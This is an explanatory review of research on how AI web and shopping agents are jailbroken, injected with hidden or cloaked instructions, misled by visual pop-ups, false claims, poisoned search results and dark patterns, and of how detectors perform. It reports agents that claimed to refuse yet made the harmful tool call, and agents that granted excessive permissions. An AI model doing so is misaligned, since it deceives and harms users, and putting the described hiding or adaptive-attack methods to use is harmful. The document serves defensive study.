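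*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison of chatbots and agents. It used 100 harmful tasks, each written in a chat version and a browser version. A chat version might ask for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version told the agent to send the email to a particular address. The GPT-4o figures given earlier come from this experiment, in which the model attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67%, but those built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%.

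Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the length of an agent's input explained the difference by placing about 25,000 tokens of HTML from a Wikipedia page before each chat request. This raised the jailbreak success rate for Gemini 1.5 but not for the other models. In some logs, the agent apologised and refused, but then continued to the next click.

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned a chatbot into an agent one part at a time to look for the cause of the added vulnerability. They used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and ten harmful requests, with three runs of each.

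| Set-up | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Chat model | 100% |
| With the user's goal also in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| With actions generated one step at a time as well | 73.3% |
| Full web agent, with a history of its actions and the pages it saw | 53.3% |

The full agent completed the harmful task in 33.3% of runs. Generating actions made no difference when the user's goal stayed out of the system prompt, where developers normally put their instructions. The agent had a component that rephrased the user's request, sometimes in milder terms. Removing that component raised clear refusals by 13 percentage points.

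These results suggest that an agent's design can weaken a model's refusals, but the experiment was small. The drop from 100% to 93.3% is a difference of two runs out of 30. Results also differed between real and simulated websites. On real sites, the agent clearly refused only 10% of the time but completed just 3.3% of the harmful tasks, because the pages were too complex for it, a limit that a more capable agent wouldn't have.

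In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues found that the gap between chatbots and agents persists. They tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 on 384 harmful requests, first in chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. Command R7B had the lowest rate, partly because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, though every such call was unsafe. The second version of each request also named the tools to use, so tool access alone may not explain the whole gap.

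The same team found a signal in the models' internal activations that accompanied refusal in chat. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only some of these calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. A written safety reminder cut the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

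Cartagena and Teixeira tested newer models but had no separate chat condition. Instead, they looked for runs in which a model refused in writing and also attempted the forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, this happened in 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a safety reminder, the rates across the six models fell to between 1% and 31%. The team scored each model's final message, so in some of these cases the model may have looked up private data and then declined to share it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) avoids that ambiguity by checking for a written refusal in the same turn as the tool call, and reports one for 33.6% of the harmful calls that went ahead.

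In a pilot in the same paper, training on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the data, sometimes made models less likely to make harmful tool calls, but this didn't work cleanly on every model. In the newest models, chat and agent behaviour can still change independently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it handled single harmful requests in chat somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as they did.

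### A rough calculation

A simple formula shows how much exposure depends on who chooses the pages. Let q be the share of pages that carry a trap, p the chance that a trap works when the agent reads it, and n the number of pages read. The chance that any one page misleads the agent is qp. If the pages are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − qp)ⁿ.

For random browsing, if q is 1 in 124,000 and p is 0.6%, the rate at which proprietary models followed planted instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' summarising test, an agent that reads 1,000 pages has about a 0.005% chance of being misled. The chance would reach one half only after about 14 million pages. But across a million users who each read 1,000 pages, the expected number of successful traps is about 48.

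A targeted attacker can make sure the agent reads the trap, so q is 1. If p is 0.5%, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, and the attacker gets 200 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The trap is slightly less likely to work each time the agent reads it than in the first case, and nearly all of the increase comes from the attacker's control over what the agent reads.

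If access limits and confirmation steps stopped four out of five successful injections from causing harm, p would fall to 0.1% and the targeted attacker's chance to about 18%.

All of these inputs are rough. The value of q probably undercounts traps, because the search looked for known phrases and would miss subtler or disguised ones. But it may overstate how often people encounter them, because it gives every page equal weight and people mostly visit popular sites, where Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections. The first p rests on 5 successes in 800 runs, and a success meant only that the model followed the planted text instead of summarising the page. The second p comes from a contest in which attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they needed to trigger. A real attacker would usually know less, but might face a weaker model.

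The least realistic assumption is that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of very strong attacks in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.) The graphical-interface results for Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, which would imply 86% after ten independent attempts, but the measured rate was still below 79% after 200.

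A likely explanation is that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios but succeed quickly in others. Repeated attempts against a difficult target therefore help less than the formula predicts. But Dziemian and colleagues also found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several families of models, so attackers can reuse what works. Once an attacker has found a text that works, the next agent to read it faces a much higher risk than 0.5%.

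## Attacks on perception: content the agent receives and the user does not see

A content injection trap exploits the difference between what a browser shows a person and what a model receives from the same web page. If a lamp seller puts a sentence in its page's code, labels or image data, the agent may read it while the user sees only lamps and prices. Franklin and colleagues describe such content as "syntactically hidden but semantically active", meaning the page's format conceals it but the model can still understand it.

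### Four ways to hide content

Franklin and colleagues divide these traps into four kinds. The simplest is web-standard obfuscation, which relies on ordinary web page features. Programmers can leave comments in a page's code that browsers don't display, and style rules can make text transparent, match its color to the background or move it off the screen. A page can also load a font that draws the wrong shapes for its characters. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDF files, explains that the words on the screen then differ from the words that software extracts.

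Dynamic cloaking gives agents a different page from the one people get. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) proposes a version in which the server checks for signs of an AI agent, such as traces of automation software. The server then sends suspected agents a page with planted instructions and everyone else a harmless page.

Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) looked for cloaking on popular sites in October 2026. They requested each page several times within a minute or two, sometimes as an ordinary Chrome browser and sometimes under the name of an AI agent. They compared the Chrome copies to measure how much each page changed on its own. Of 4,705 sites, 21% refused a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User and about 5% sent it different content, though an unknown bot also got different content on 3% of sites.

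Only four sites sent agents, but not browsers, text written for AI systems. Two supplied documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text. The true number may be higher, because the researchers' requests didn't come from the AI companies' addresses, and a site could send its agent page only to visitors it has verified.

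The third kind, steganographic payloads, hides signals in media files. The framework uses this name for two techniques. One stores text in the least significant digits of a picture's colour values, where the change is too slight to notice. An agent would need to run a program to extract the text. The other adjusts the pixels or sound so that the model responds as though it had received an instruction. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a user asked an innocent question about a picture or sound clip and the model followed an instruction hidden in it.

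Syntactic masking uses a formatting language, such as Markdown or LaTeX, to get instructions past a filter. For example, a filter may check the address that a Markdown link leads to but ignore the clickable words, which still enter the model's context window. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for this kind of attack is limited. In their main example, scientists hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers as white or tiny text. But the colour and size of the text hid the instructions, and LaTeX was only the tool for writing them.

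### One sentence in four formats

Whether hidden content reaches the model depends on how the page is represented. Suppose a lamp shop's page contains the sentence "The shop's cat is called Biscuit", which is harmless and easy to recognise in an agent's answer. The table shows when the model would receive it.

| Where the sentence is | Extracted text | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
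| Comment in the code | Usually not | Yes | No | No |
| Text removed from display by a style rule | Often | Yes | No | No |
| White text on a white background | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-pixel text marked as hidden from screen readers | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Alternative text for a picture | Depends on the tool | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary visible paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

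W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* shows that the tree leaves out text if a style rule removes it from display or a label marks it as hidden from assistive software. But Boxhall, Gash and Kearney explain in *Hiding and updating content* that text that is merely invisible on screen stays in the tree unless the page explicitly excludes it.

Results for extracted text vary because extractors differ. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. The text extractor dropped two, one in a code comment and one in a picture's alternative text. It kept the other four, including three that were invisible to a person, because it collected the page's text without applying the style rules. Chen, Chen and Karray's extractor, by contrast, first determines each element's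 style, then separates visible text from hidden text.

An agent can receive hidden instructions without obeying them. Saxton's agents answered the question about bins correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted and obeyed none of them. However, this was one person's test of one system, and some of the instructions, such as one to email configuration files to an outside address, were easy to recognise as suspicious.

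Plain text also loses the markup showing that a sentence was hidden. This may be why Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed planted instructions most often in that format.

Screenshots keep out more of the hidden text than any other input, but not all of it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites one case in which the Comet browser processed screenshots containing text too faint for people to notice, and another in which instructions became visible only after software had shrunk the image.

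An agent that reads a page in several formats, as Vardanyan recommends for reliability, receives any content that gets through in at least one of them. A second format could help if the model noticed a mismatch between the two, but there is little evidence that it does. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site, and attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 with a screenshot added. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

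### How often hidden text changes a summary

The framework's main figure for hidden text, that it altered 15–29% of summaries, comes from *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025). The researchers built about 280 simple web pages, including product listings, news articles and reviews. Half were clean, and the other half were copies with an instruction hidden in one of eight places, chosen at random. Two models wrote a one-paragraph summary of each page, and the researchers checked by hand whether the instruction had influenced it. In one case, an instruction in a metadata tag led a model to summarize customer reviews in the voice of a pirate.

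The attack worked on 41 pages with Llama 4 Scout and on 22 with Gemma 9B. The percentages are shares of the 140 injected pages, not of all 280 as the framework's wording suggests. Across the two models, 23 successes came from metadata tags, 19 from code comments, 19 from transparent text and 2 from hidden scripts. None came from alternative text, screen-reader labels or text that a style rule removed from display, although Franklin and colleagues mention screen-reader labels when they cite the result.

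Each model received the full HTML along with the visible text, so the results apply most to systems that pass a page's code to the model. Neither model could take actions, and both date from 2024 or early 2025. The experiment shows that text hidden from readers may change what a model writes, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen with a current agent.

### Pop-ups with a hidden destination

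An agent that works only from screenshots misses most hidden text, but an attacker can still change what appears on the screen. In visual prompt injection, misleading visual content such as a pop-up draws the agent away from its task. AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, tests defences against these attacks.

The study's pop-ups look like ordinary notices that ask visitors to prove they are human, sign in or allow notifications. Everyone can see the text, but the screenshot doesn't show where the button leads, which is written only in the page's code. Clicking it starts a download or opens a fake page that asks for a password or permission. The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes to make 180 pages for each of two agents. One agent saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's clickable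 elements. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed something into the fake sign-in page or granted the permission. With no defence, attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs for the screenshot agent and 89.3% for the other. The team then tested ten defences on the screenshot agent and eleven on the other. For each page and defence, an attacking model could try up to ten versions of the pop-up, using the defence's responses as feedback.

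The adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, only slightly more often than attacks with no defence in place. Most of the defences had barely reduced the success of the original pop-ups, so adaptation mattered most against the few more effective defences. SnapGuard, a detector that analyses screenshots, had reduced the success rate to 24% for the screenshot agent and 16% for the other agent. The adapted pop-ups raised those rates to 78% and 81%.

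The adapted pop-ups also worked on two other open models, with average success rates of 84–95%. Zhang and colleagues did not test any frontier model as an agent, so these rates may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

### Detectors and false alarms

Detectors check a page for planted instructions before the agent acts on it, and some look for signs of concealment. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser tool that inspects the style of each piece of text, including its opacity and font size. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that finds hidden prompts in PDF and HTML documents. The tool found the prompt in all 113 real documents that contained a hidden one, and raised no alarm on six where the prompt was visible. Six documents are too few for a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate. Tools that look for concealment also, by design, miss instructions in plain sight.

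Other detectors judge what the text is trying to do. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as detectors of this type. The team, from Perplexity and Purdue University, built 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains a planted instruction, so a detector can't score well just by learning which topics or writing styles attackers favour. Of the planted instructions, 32,187 came from real pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy.

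Each page comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The team kept a pair only if the instruction appeared in all four formats. The benchmark can therefore show how well a model detects the same attack in each format, but not which attacks a format would have removed.

The table gives results for some of the models across the three text formats. It also includes BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector the team trained on the paired pages.

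| Detector | Clean pages wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4–7.4% | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8–4.8% | 86–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.8–15.1% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1–21.2% | 88–89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.0–27.6% | 86–89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9–71.1% | 63–65% |

Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms partly because it was less likely to flag anything. Its scores on HTML imply that it missed about a fifth of the attacks.

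Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when nearly all pages are clean. Let q be the share of pages that carry a trap, t the share of traps the detector catches, and f the share of clean pages it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

qt / (qt + (1 − q)f).

On HTML, BrowseSafe-Guard detects about 98% of traps and wrongly flags 1.35% of clean pages. If one page in 100 carries a trap, as might happen in a heavily targeted inbox, about 42% of alarms are real. At the rate of 1 in 124,000 that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, only about one alarm in 1,700 is real. The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary pages, because the benchmark's clean pages are copies of attack pages with the attack removed, and they keep any harmless instructions that resemble an attack.

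The researchers also had a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, screen pages for an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector wrongly blocked 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original planted instructions, but an attacker who could revise each instruction up to 64 times still succeeded on 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without the detector.

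Zhang and colleagues found a worse version of this trade-off when they retrained a detector on their own attack pages. The detector stopped all of the original pop-up attacks, but it also flagged harmless versions of the same pop-ups 39% of the time for the screenshot agent and 77% of the time for the other agent.

Even capable models may need a separate detector. They can recognise many attacks themselves, but BrowseSafe++ found that this often did not stop them from following planted instructions. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model had flagged that instruction when asked only to look for attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%.

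These figures overstate how often an attacker would succeed. Any step towards carrying out the planted instruction counted as following it, and the agents were told to finish their work without pausing for confirmation. In a separate test of 1,024 tasks, the original instructions fully achieved the attacker's goal in 2.1% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 0.5% with GPT-5.5.

A detector can catch attacks that an agent would otherwise act on, but its false alarms should have mild consequences. If an alarm only makes the agent ask before it pays or sends anything, a false one adds a single click for the user, whereas blocking the page may keep the user from getting the item they wanted.

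### Alternative text, small print and open notes

Alternative text describes a picture for people who can't see it. Many agents receive this text and most sighted users never see it, but an honest description isn't a trap, because its author isn't trying to mislead an agent. Some designers also write text specifically for screen readers and keep it off the screen. Indiana University's *Hidden content and web page accessibility* lists this as a normal technique. A detector that treated all such text as hostile would penalise well-built pages, and one that deleted it could remove the labels an agent needs to fill in a form.

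An instruction to agents placed in alternative text is a trap that sighted users don't see, but a blind user with a screen reader could hear it. A page can also hide content from the agent. If it marks a visible warning as hidden from screen readers, an agent using the accessibility tree will miss it, though every sighted user can read it. A seller could do this on purpose, but the framework's four kinds all involve adding content for the agent, not removing it.

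Small print is harder to classify because a person can read it with some effort. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its letters were no more than one pixel tall or if its contrast with the background was below 4.5, on a scale where 1 means identical colours. Under the contrast rule, delivery terms in pale grey could count as hidden even though many shoppers could read them.

An agent that reads a page's extracted text gets the small print as clearly as the headline, and may notice a $9 delivery charge that its user would have overlooked. A seller who hides a charge in small print is trying to mislead people, so the small print isn't an agent trap. It becomes one if the seller adds a sentence, in letters of any size, telling agents to leave the charge out of their comparison.

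A visible note addressed to AI assistants hides nothing and may be useful. For example, a software company might warn coding agents that its old documentation is out of date. Many sites put notes for AI systems in a file called llms.txt, which anyone can open but few users would think to. Chen, Chen and Karray found this file on 17% of 6,648 domains. On about 70 sites, the file contained instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend.

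Including a site's request in the file made all six models tested more likely to follow it, even when the system prompt described retrieved text as untrusted. If an agent is supposed to compare lamps fairly, a request to recommend the site's own products fits the general definition of an agent trap. It isn't content injection, though, because the site makes the request openly. The warning about old documentation is neither an agent trap nor content injection.

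### Does the content have to be hidden?

An attack can work on a model without being hidden from people. Every shopper could see the fake reviews in StakeBench, and Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups were also visible. In BrowseSafe++, 76% of the planted instructions were in ordinary paragraphs, users' posts or the body of shared documents, and only about 2% were in code comments or hidden text. The benchmark probably understates how often instructions are hidden, because the researchers moved or discarded those that didn't appear in every format.

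Hiding an instruction can even weaken an attack. It usually removes the text from screenshots, and in HTML the model may be able to tell from the surrounding code that someone concealed it. But hiding gives the attacker more time, because it keeps the instruction from users, who might grow suspicious, and from moderators, who would delete it.

Attackers can also conceal an attack's purpose from the agent, which can affect whether the attack works. When Zhang and colleagues tested older pop-ups that openly stated the malicious request, several defences reduced the success rate to almost zero. Most of the team's defences did little against pop-ups with ordinary wording and a concealed destination. The two sets of pop-ups differed in other ways too, but the result suggests a defence that doesn't depend on recognising hostile language, such as software that checks where a button leads before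 the agent clicks it.

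## Attacks on reasoning: content that misleads without giving orders

A semantic manipulation trap steers an agent through the information it supplies rather than by giving orders. The agent keeps working on the user's task but reaches the conclusion the trap-setter wants. Suppose a user asks for the best desk lamp under $40, and a seller's page claims that its lamp won a laboratory test that never took place. The page contains no injected instruction such as "assistants must choose this lamp", but an agent that believes the claim will choose the lamp for what looks like a good reason.

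Several defences against injection don't help here. A detector that looks for instructions won't find any, and a label marking the text as a shop's doesn't show whether the shop's claim is true.

Franklin and colleagues divide these traps into biased wording, persona hyperstition, and "oversight and critic evasion". In critic evasion, an attacker words harmful content so that a second model that checks the agent's work accepts it as legitimate.

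### Framing, anchoring and false authority

Biased wording can change a judgement through framing, which presents the same facts differently. It can also use anchoring, which pulls later judgements towards an early number or statement, even an arbitrary one, or false authority, which makes a claim seem credible by invoking an expert or a standard. Franklin and colleagues give the example of "the industry-standard solution", which sounds like a fact but is hard to check.

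The paper cites experiments in which such cues changed models' behaviour. Models gave different answers to logically equivalent maths problems depending on whether the wording used "more", "less" or "equal". They also judged the same text differently when it was attributed to a different author. Shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. Some of the evidence fits less well. For example, the paper discusses anchoring alongside the finding that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input, but that finding is about the position of information, not the influence of an earlier claim.

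These experiments show that wording can change a model's choices, but not how much that change is worth to a seller. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the smallest premium, as a fraction of the rival's price, at which the model chose the product at most half the time. The table gives results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, choosing headphones.

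| Sentence added to the product | Price premium it offsets |
|---|---|
| Only a few are left in stock | 1.6% |
| A neutral fact | 2.0% |
| Best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the rival's text says 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% |

The last row is the clearest case of framing because both product descriptions contain the same fact. The better wording was worth about $29 on a $130 pair of headphones. Other changes of form, such as giving a percentage instead of a fraction, had no effect. Appeals to authority worked only when they were relevant. For example, praise from audio experts was worth 1.9% on a coffee machine.

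The effects also varied between models, and the keep-or-return wording had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The exact premiums are uncertain, since rephrasing the shopper's request shifted some of them by up to about eight percentage points, and choosing between two product cards is much simpler than choosing in a real shop.

Framing can be visual too. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark of paired tasks that differ only in the chart the agent sees.

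### Stories that feed back into a model

Online descriptions of a model's personality can shape its behaviour, an effect called persona hyperstition. The effect can reinforce itself, because when the model produces text that fits a description, people have more reason to repeat the description. In an invented example from Franklin and colleagues, a bot that the internet often calls "RoboStalin" eventually gives its surname as "Stalin".

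They compare this to the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which people change their behaviour in response to a label, and the label's meaning then changes with them. They suggest the same mechanism was "arguably" at work when Grok, the chatbot on X, made odd statements about its identity in July 2025. They also mention that Claude can settle into a quasi-mystical persona when it talks with other copies of itself. Anthropic documented this, and public discussion may have reinforced it.

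Neither case is good evidence of a trap. Franklin and colleagues identify nobody who planted the descriptions to change the model, and the models' own training could explain much of the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Semantic manipulation as a category does have them, but for persona hyperstition the paper gives only examples and analogies, with no experiment in which someone planted a story and measured the result.

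### Lying to the agent

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that defences against injection miss the simpler attack of lying. In one example, a website sells airline tickets for £100 and tells agents to ignore cheaper competitors. Removing that instruction leaves only an ordinary offer. Another site sells tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. This page contains no instruction to remove, but if the promise is false, the agent will buy an expensive ticket that it mistakes for a bargain.

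An agent can't avoid the problem by refusing to be persuaded, because it has to act on what it finds. It also can't rely on how a claim is written, since a lie can look exactly like the truth. Schlichtkrull concludes that an agent needs outside evidence about both the claim and its source. The paper proposes four axes for describing these attacks:

- **Intentionality** runs from honest rumours and satire to disinformation and "botbait", which is disinformation made specifically to fool agents.
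- **Memory exploitation** concerns whether the content works by planting something for the agent to recall later, as poisoned stored knowledge does.
- **Desired result** may be an action by the agent, an action by its user, or help with another attack.
- **Specificity** runs from content left for any passing agent to content made for a single one.

In one real case of botbait, people posted fake eBay listings for scarce graphics cards. The listings warned human readers not to buy, so that only automated buyers would order.

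The proposed defence uses the steps of automated fact-checking. The agent picks out the claims worth checking, looks for evidence elsewhere, assesses the source, decides what to believe and explains the decision to the user. To test the idea, Schlichtkrull asked 19 models from 2024 and 2025 to decide whether to include each of 60 invented documents in a summary for a user. The documents included appeals from fake charities and advertisements for useless products.

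On average, the models passed on 88.6% of the documents, and 99.5% of the charity appeals. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, 61.7%. Its rate fell to 15.0% when the prompt included a sentence refuting the document, to 1.7% with a critical note about the source, and to zero with both. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90.0% to 45.0% with the refutation, 25.0% with the source note, and 6.7% with both.

The models achieved these reductions with correct fact-checks that Schlichtkrull wrote for the experiment. Producing a correct fact-check is harder than using one, and the best automated systems correctly judge only 60–65% of real claims. Attackers can also plant false evidence where the checker will look. Since all 60 documents were attacks, a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, so the results don't show how many honest charities a more suspicious agent would turn away.

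### Poisoned results and mazes

An agent that looks for outside evidence is safer only if the evidence is sound. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker controls part of what an agent's tools return. In one kind of attack, the attacker poisons search results to make the agent believe something false. The other is a navigational trap, which the paper calls "the Maze". Fake research papers cite one another in a loop, and the agent wastes time following the references even if it believes none of the papers' claims.

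For poisoned results, the agent judged whether a claim was true. The researchers measured its drift rate:

drift rate = wrong verdicts ÷ (all answers − abstentions).

The drift rate excludes abstentions because an agent that admits it can't tell hasn't adopted the false belief. The exclusion makes the rate a poor guide to the total number of errors. An agent that abstains on 90 of 100 claims and gets five of the other ten wrong has a drift rate of 50%. An agent that answers all 100 and gets 40 wrong has a lower rate, 40%, despite making eight times as many mistakes.

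The main experiment used five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without poisoning, their verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time. With one poisoned passage among ten search results, the drift rate was 40.2%. It rose to 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five, so the first poisoned passage had most of the effect. Passages in the style of a neutral news report misled the agents more often (54.8%) than rumours (36.9%) or formal passages full of citations (42.4%). The researchers suggest that models have learned to distrust openly persuasive text.

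They also report that agents wrongly rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious, as in "results suggest" (14.5% versus 6.8%). These rates reflect only about ten and five errors across all the models, so the finding needs a larger test.

The team then repeated both attacks on newer models, with half of the search results poisoned.

| Model | Drift rate | Runs that entered the maze |
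|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The drift rate averaged 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the older models. The rate of entering the maze averaged 72.7%, the same as for the older models, excluding Llama 3, which rarely followed references.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to one attack barely predicts resistance to the other. Their strongest evidence is that a statistical model trained on the outcomes of one attack predicted the outcomes of the other only slightly better than chance. In the table, however, the two AI models that best resisted false results were also the two that entered the maze least often. A developer still has to test for both attacks, because even Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered the maze in more than half of its runs.

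The experiment gives the attacker more power than someone who can only publish a web page, because that person would rarely control half of an agent's search results. The test with one poisoned passage in ten is closer to what such an attacker could do, but the researchers ran it only on the older models.

### Dark patterns and stronger models

Websites already manipulate people with dark patterns, which are deceptive interface designs such as a pre-ticked box that adds an item to the basket, a false countdown, or a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) tested whether these patterns also work on agents. The benchmark has 600 generated tasks and 100 from real websites, and an agent can complete all of them without falling for the pattern.

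Dark patterns steered the six agents tested, which used models from 2024 and 2025, in 60–79% of runs on the generated tasks and 55–71% on the real sites. The rates for people were 31% and 33%. Without the patterns, agents completed almost all of the generated tasks. The gap between people and agents was largest for social proof, such as claims about how many others are buying, with rates of 18% for people and 60–94% for agents. Sneaking, such as slipping an extra item into the basket, worked on 55% of people, slightly more than the 50% for the best agent.

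The generated tasks may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers had a model make each pattern harder after an agent tried it. The results from real sites suggest this isn't the main explanation.

Cuvin and colleagues also found that more capable models could be easier to steer. Dark patterns succeeded about 40% of the time against the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL and 74% against the largest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from about 38% to 71% when the model could reason for longer. In one logged example, the model dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing when it reasoned only a little. When it reasoned more, it closed the pop-up but later took the advertisement as a sign that the product might be worthwhile, and chose it.

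The trend had exceptions. The rate for OpenAI's o3 stayed between 67% and 70% at every level of reasoning, and GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o. Part of the increase may reflect competence, since a weak model can fail before it reaches the dark pattern. The largest Qwen model completed the user's task about three times as often as the smallest.

Newer work on shopping agents suggests the opposite. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces in which exactly one product best meets each user's request. They ran every task on a neutral version of the site and on one that used common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, charges added late in the purchase and scarcity claims. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the neutral sites and 17.3% of the time on the others.

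Stronger models and more reasoning helped here. On the general shopping site with all the sales techniques switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% of the time with a lot. GPT-4o and GPT-5 almost never bought it.

The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. DECEPTICON measures whether a particular trick worked, while CAVEAT measures whether the agent found the best product. They also tested models from different generations. Another possible explanation is that extra reasoning helps when it leads an agent to look at more products, and hurts when the agent only thinks longer about what the seller has shown it.

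A harder test in CAVEAT fits that explanation. With 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best one in 90% of runs on the neutral site. On the site with sales techniques, it always stopped at the first page and bought the best product in none of 50 runs. When the researchers required it to write down the user's objective before browsing and verify its choice before buying, the rate rose to 80%. With the same method, Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached only 4.2% on easier tasks.

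### What makes persuasion an attack?

Every seller tries to influence buyers, so influence alone can't make content an attack. It could depend on whether the content is false, whether its author means to mislead, or whether the author designed it for machines. Four cases from the lamp purchase show what each test leaves out:

- An honest advertisement truthfully states that 10,000 customers chose the lamp.
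- A slanted review mentions only the lamp's stiff switch, which is a real fault.
- A fake review praises the lamp, although its author never owned one.
- A forged price shows $29 on the product page, but the shop charges $49.

**Falsity.** Buecheler and colleagues use truthfulness to separate ethical content from unethical content. By this test, an honest advertisement is acceptable, but a fake review or a forged price is not. The test also rules out innocent mistakes, such as a price that went out of date overnight, and it allows true content that misleads. In one CAVEAT experiment, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the page and changed nothing else. Agents bought it in none of 60 runs before the move and in 48 of 60 afterwards.

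Cuvin and colleagues distinguish dark patterns, which require an intention to deceive or manipulate, from advertising, in which law and convention forbid deception. Judging by intent works better for the slanted review because it separates a disappointed customer's sincere complaint about the switch from the same sentence posted by a rival seller to drive agents away, although the agent sees the same words in both cases.

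Harm can also occur without any intent to deceive. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Authority Drift*, gave agents tasks that required permission to use files, photos or other data. When the screen highlighted and preselected a broader permission than the task needed, three models completed 98–100% of the tasks but chose the minimum permission only 12–40% of the time. On a neutral screen, two of them chose it 72–82% of the time. Ordinary interface design can therefore make an agent grant too much access while the user sees a finished task.

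Part of the definition of an agent trap is that it is designed for machines. Botbait meets this test, but most dark patterns don't, even though they steer agents more often than they steer people. Designing content for machines isn't suspicious in itself. For example, a shop that lists its lamps' dimensions in a form agents can easily read is helping the user.

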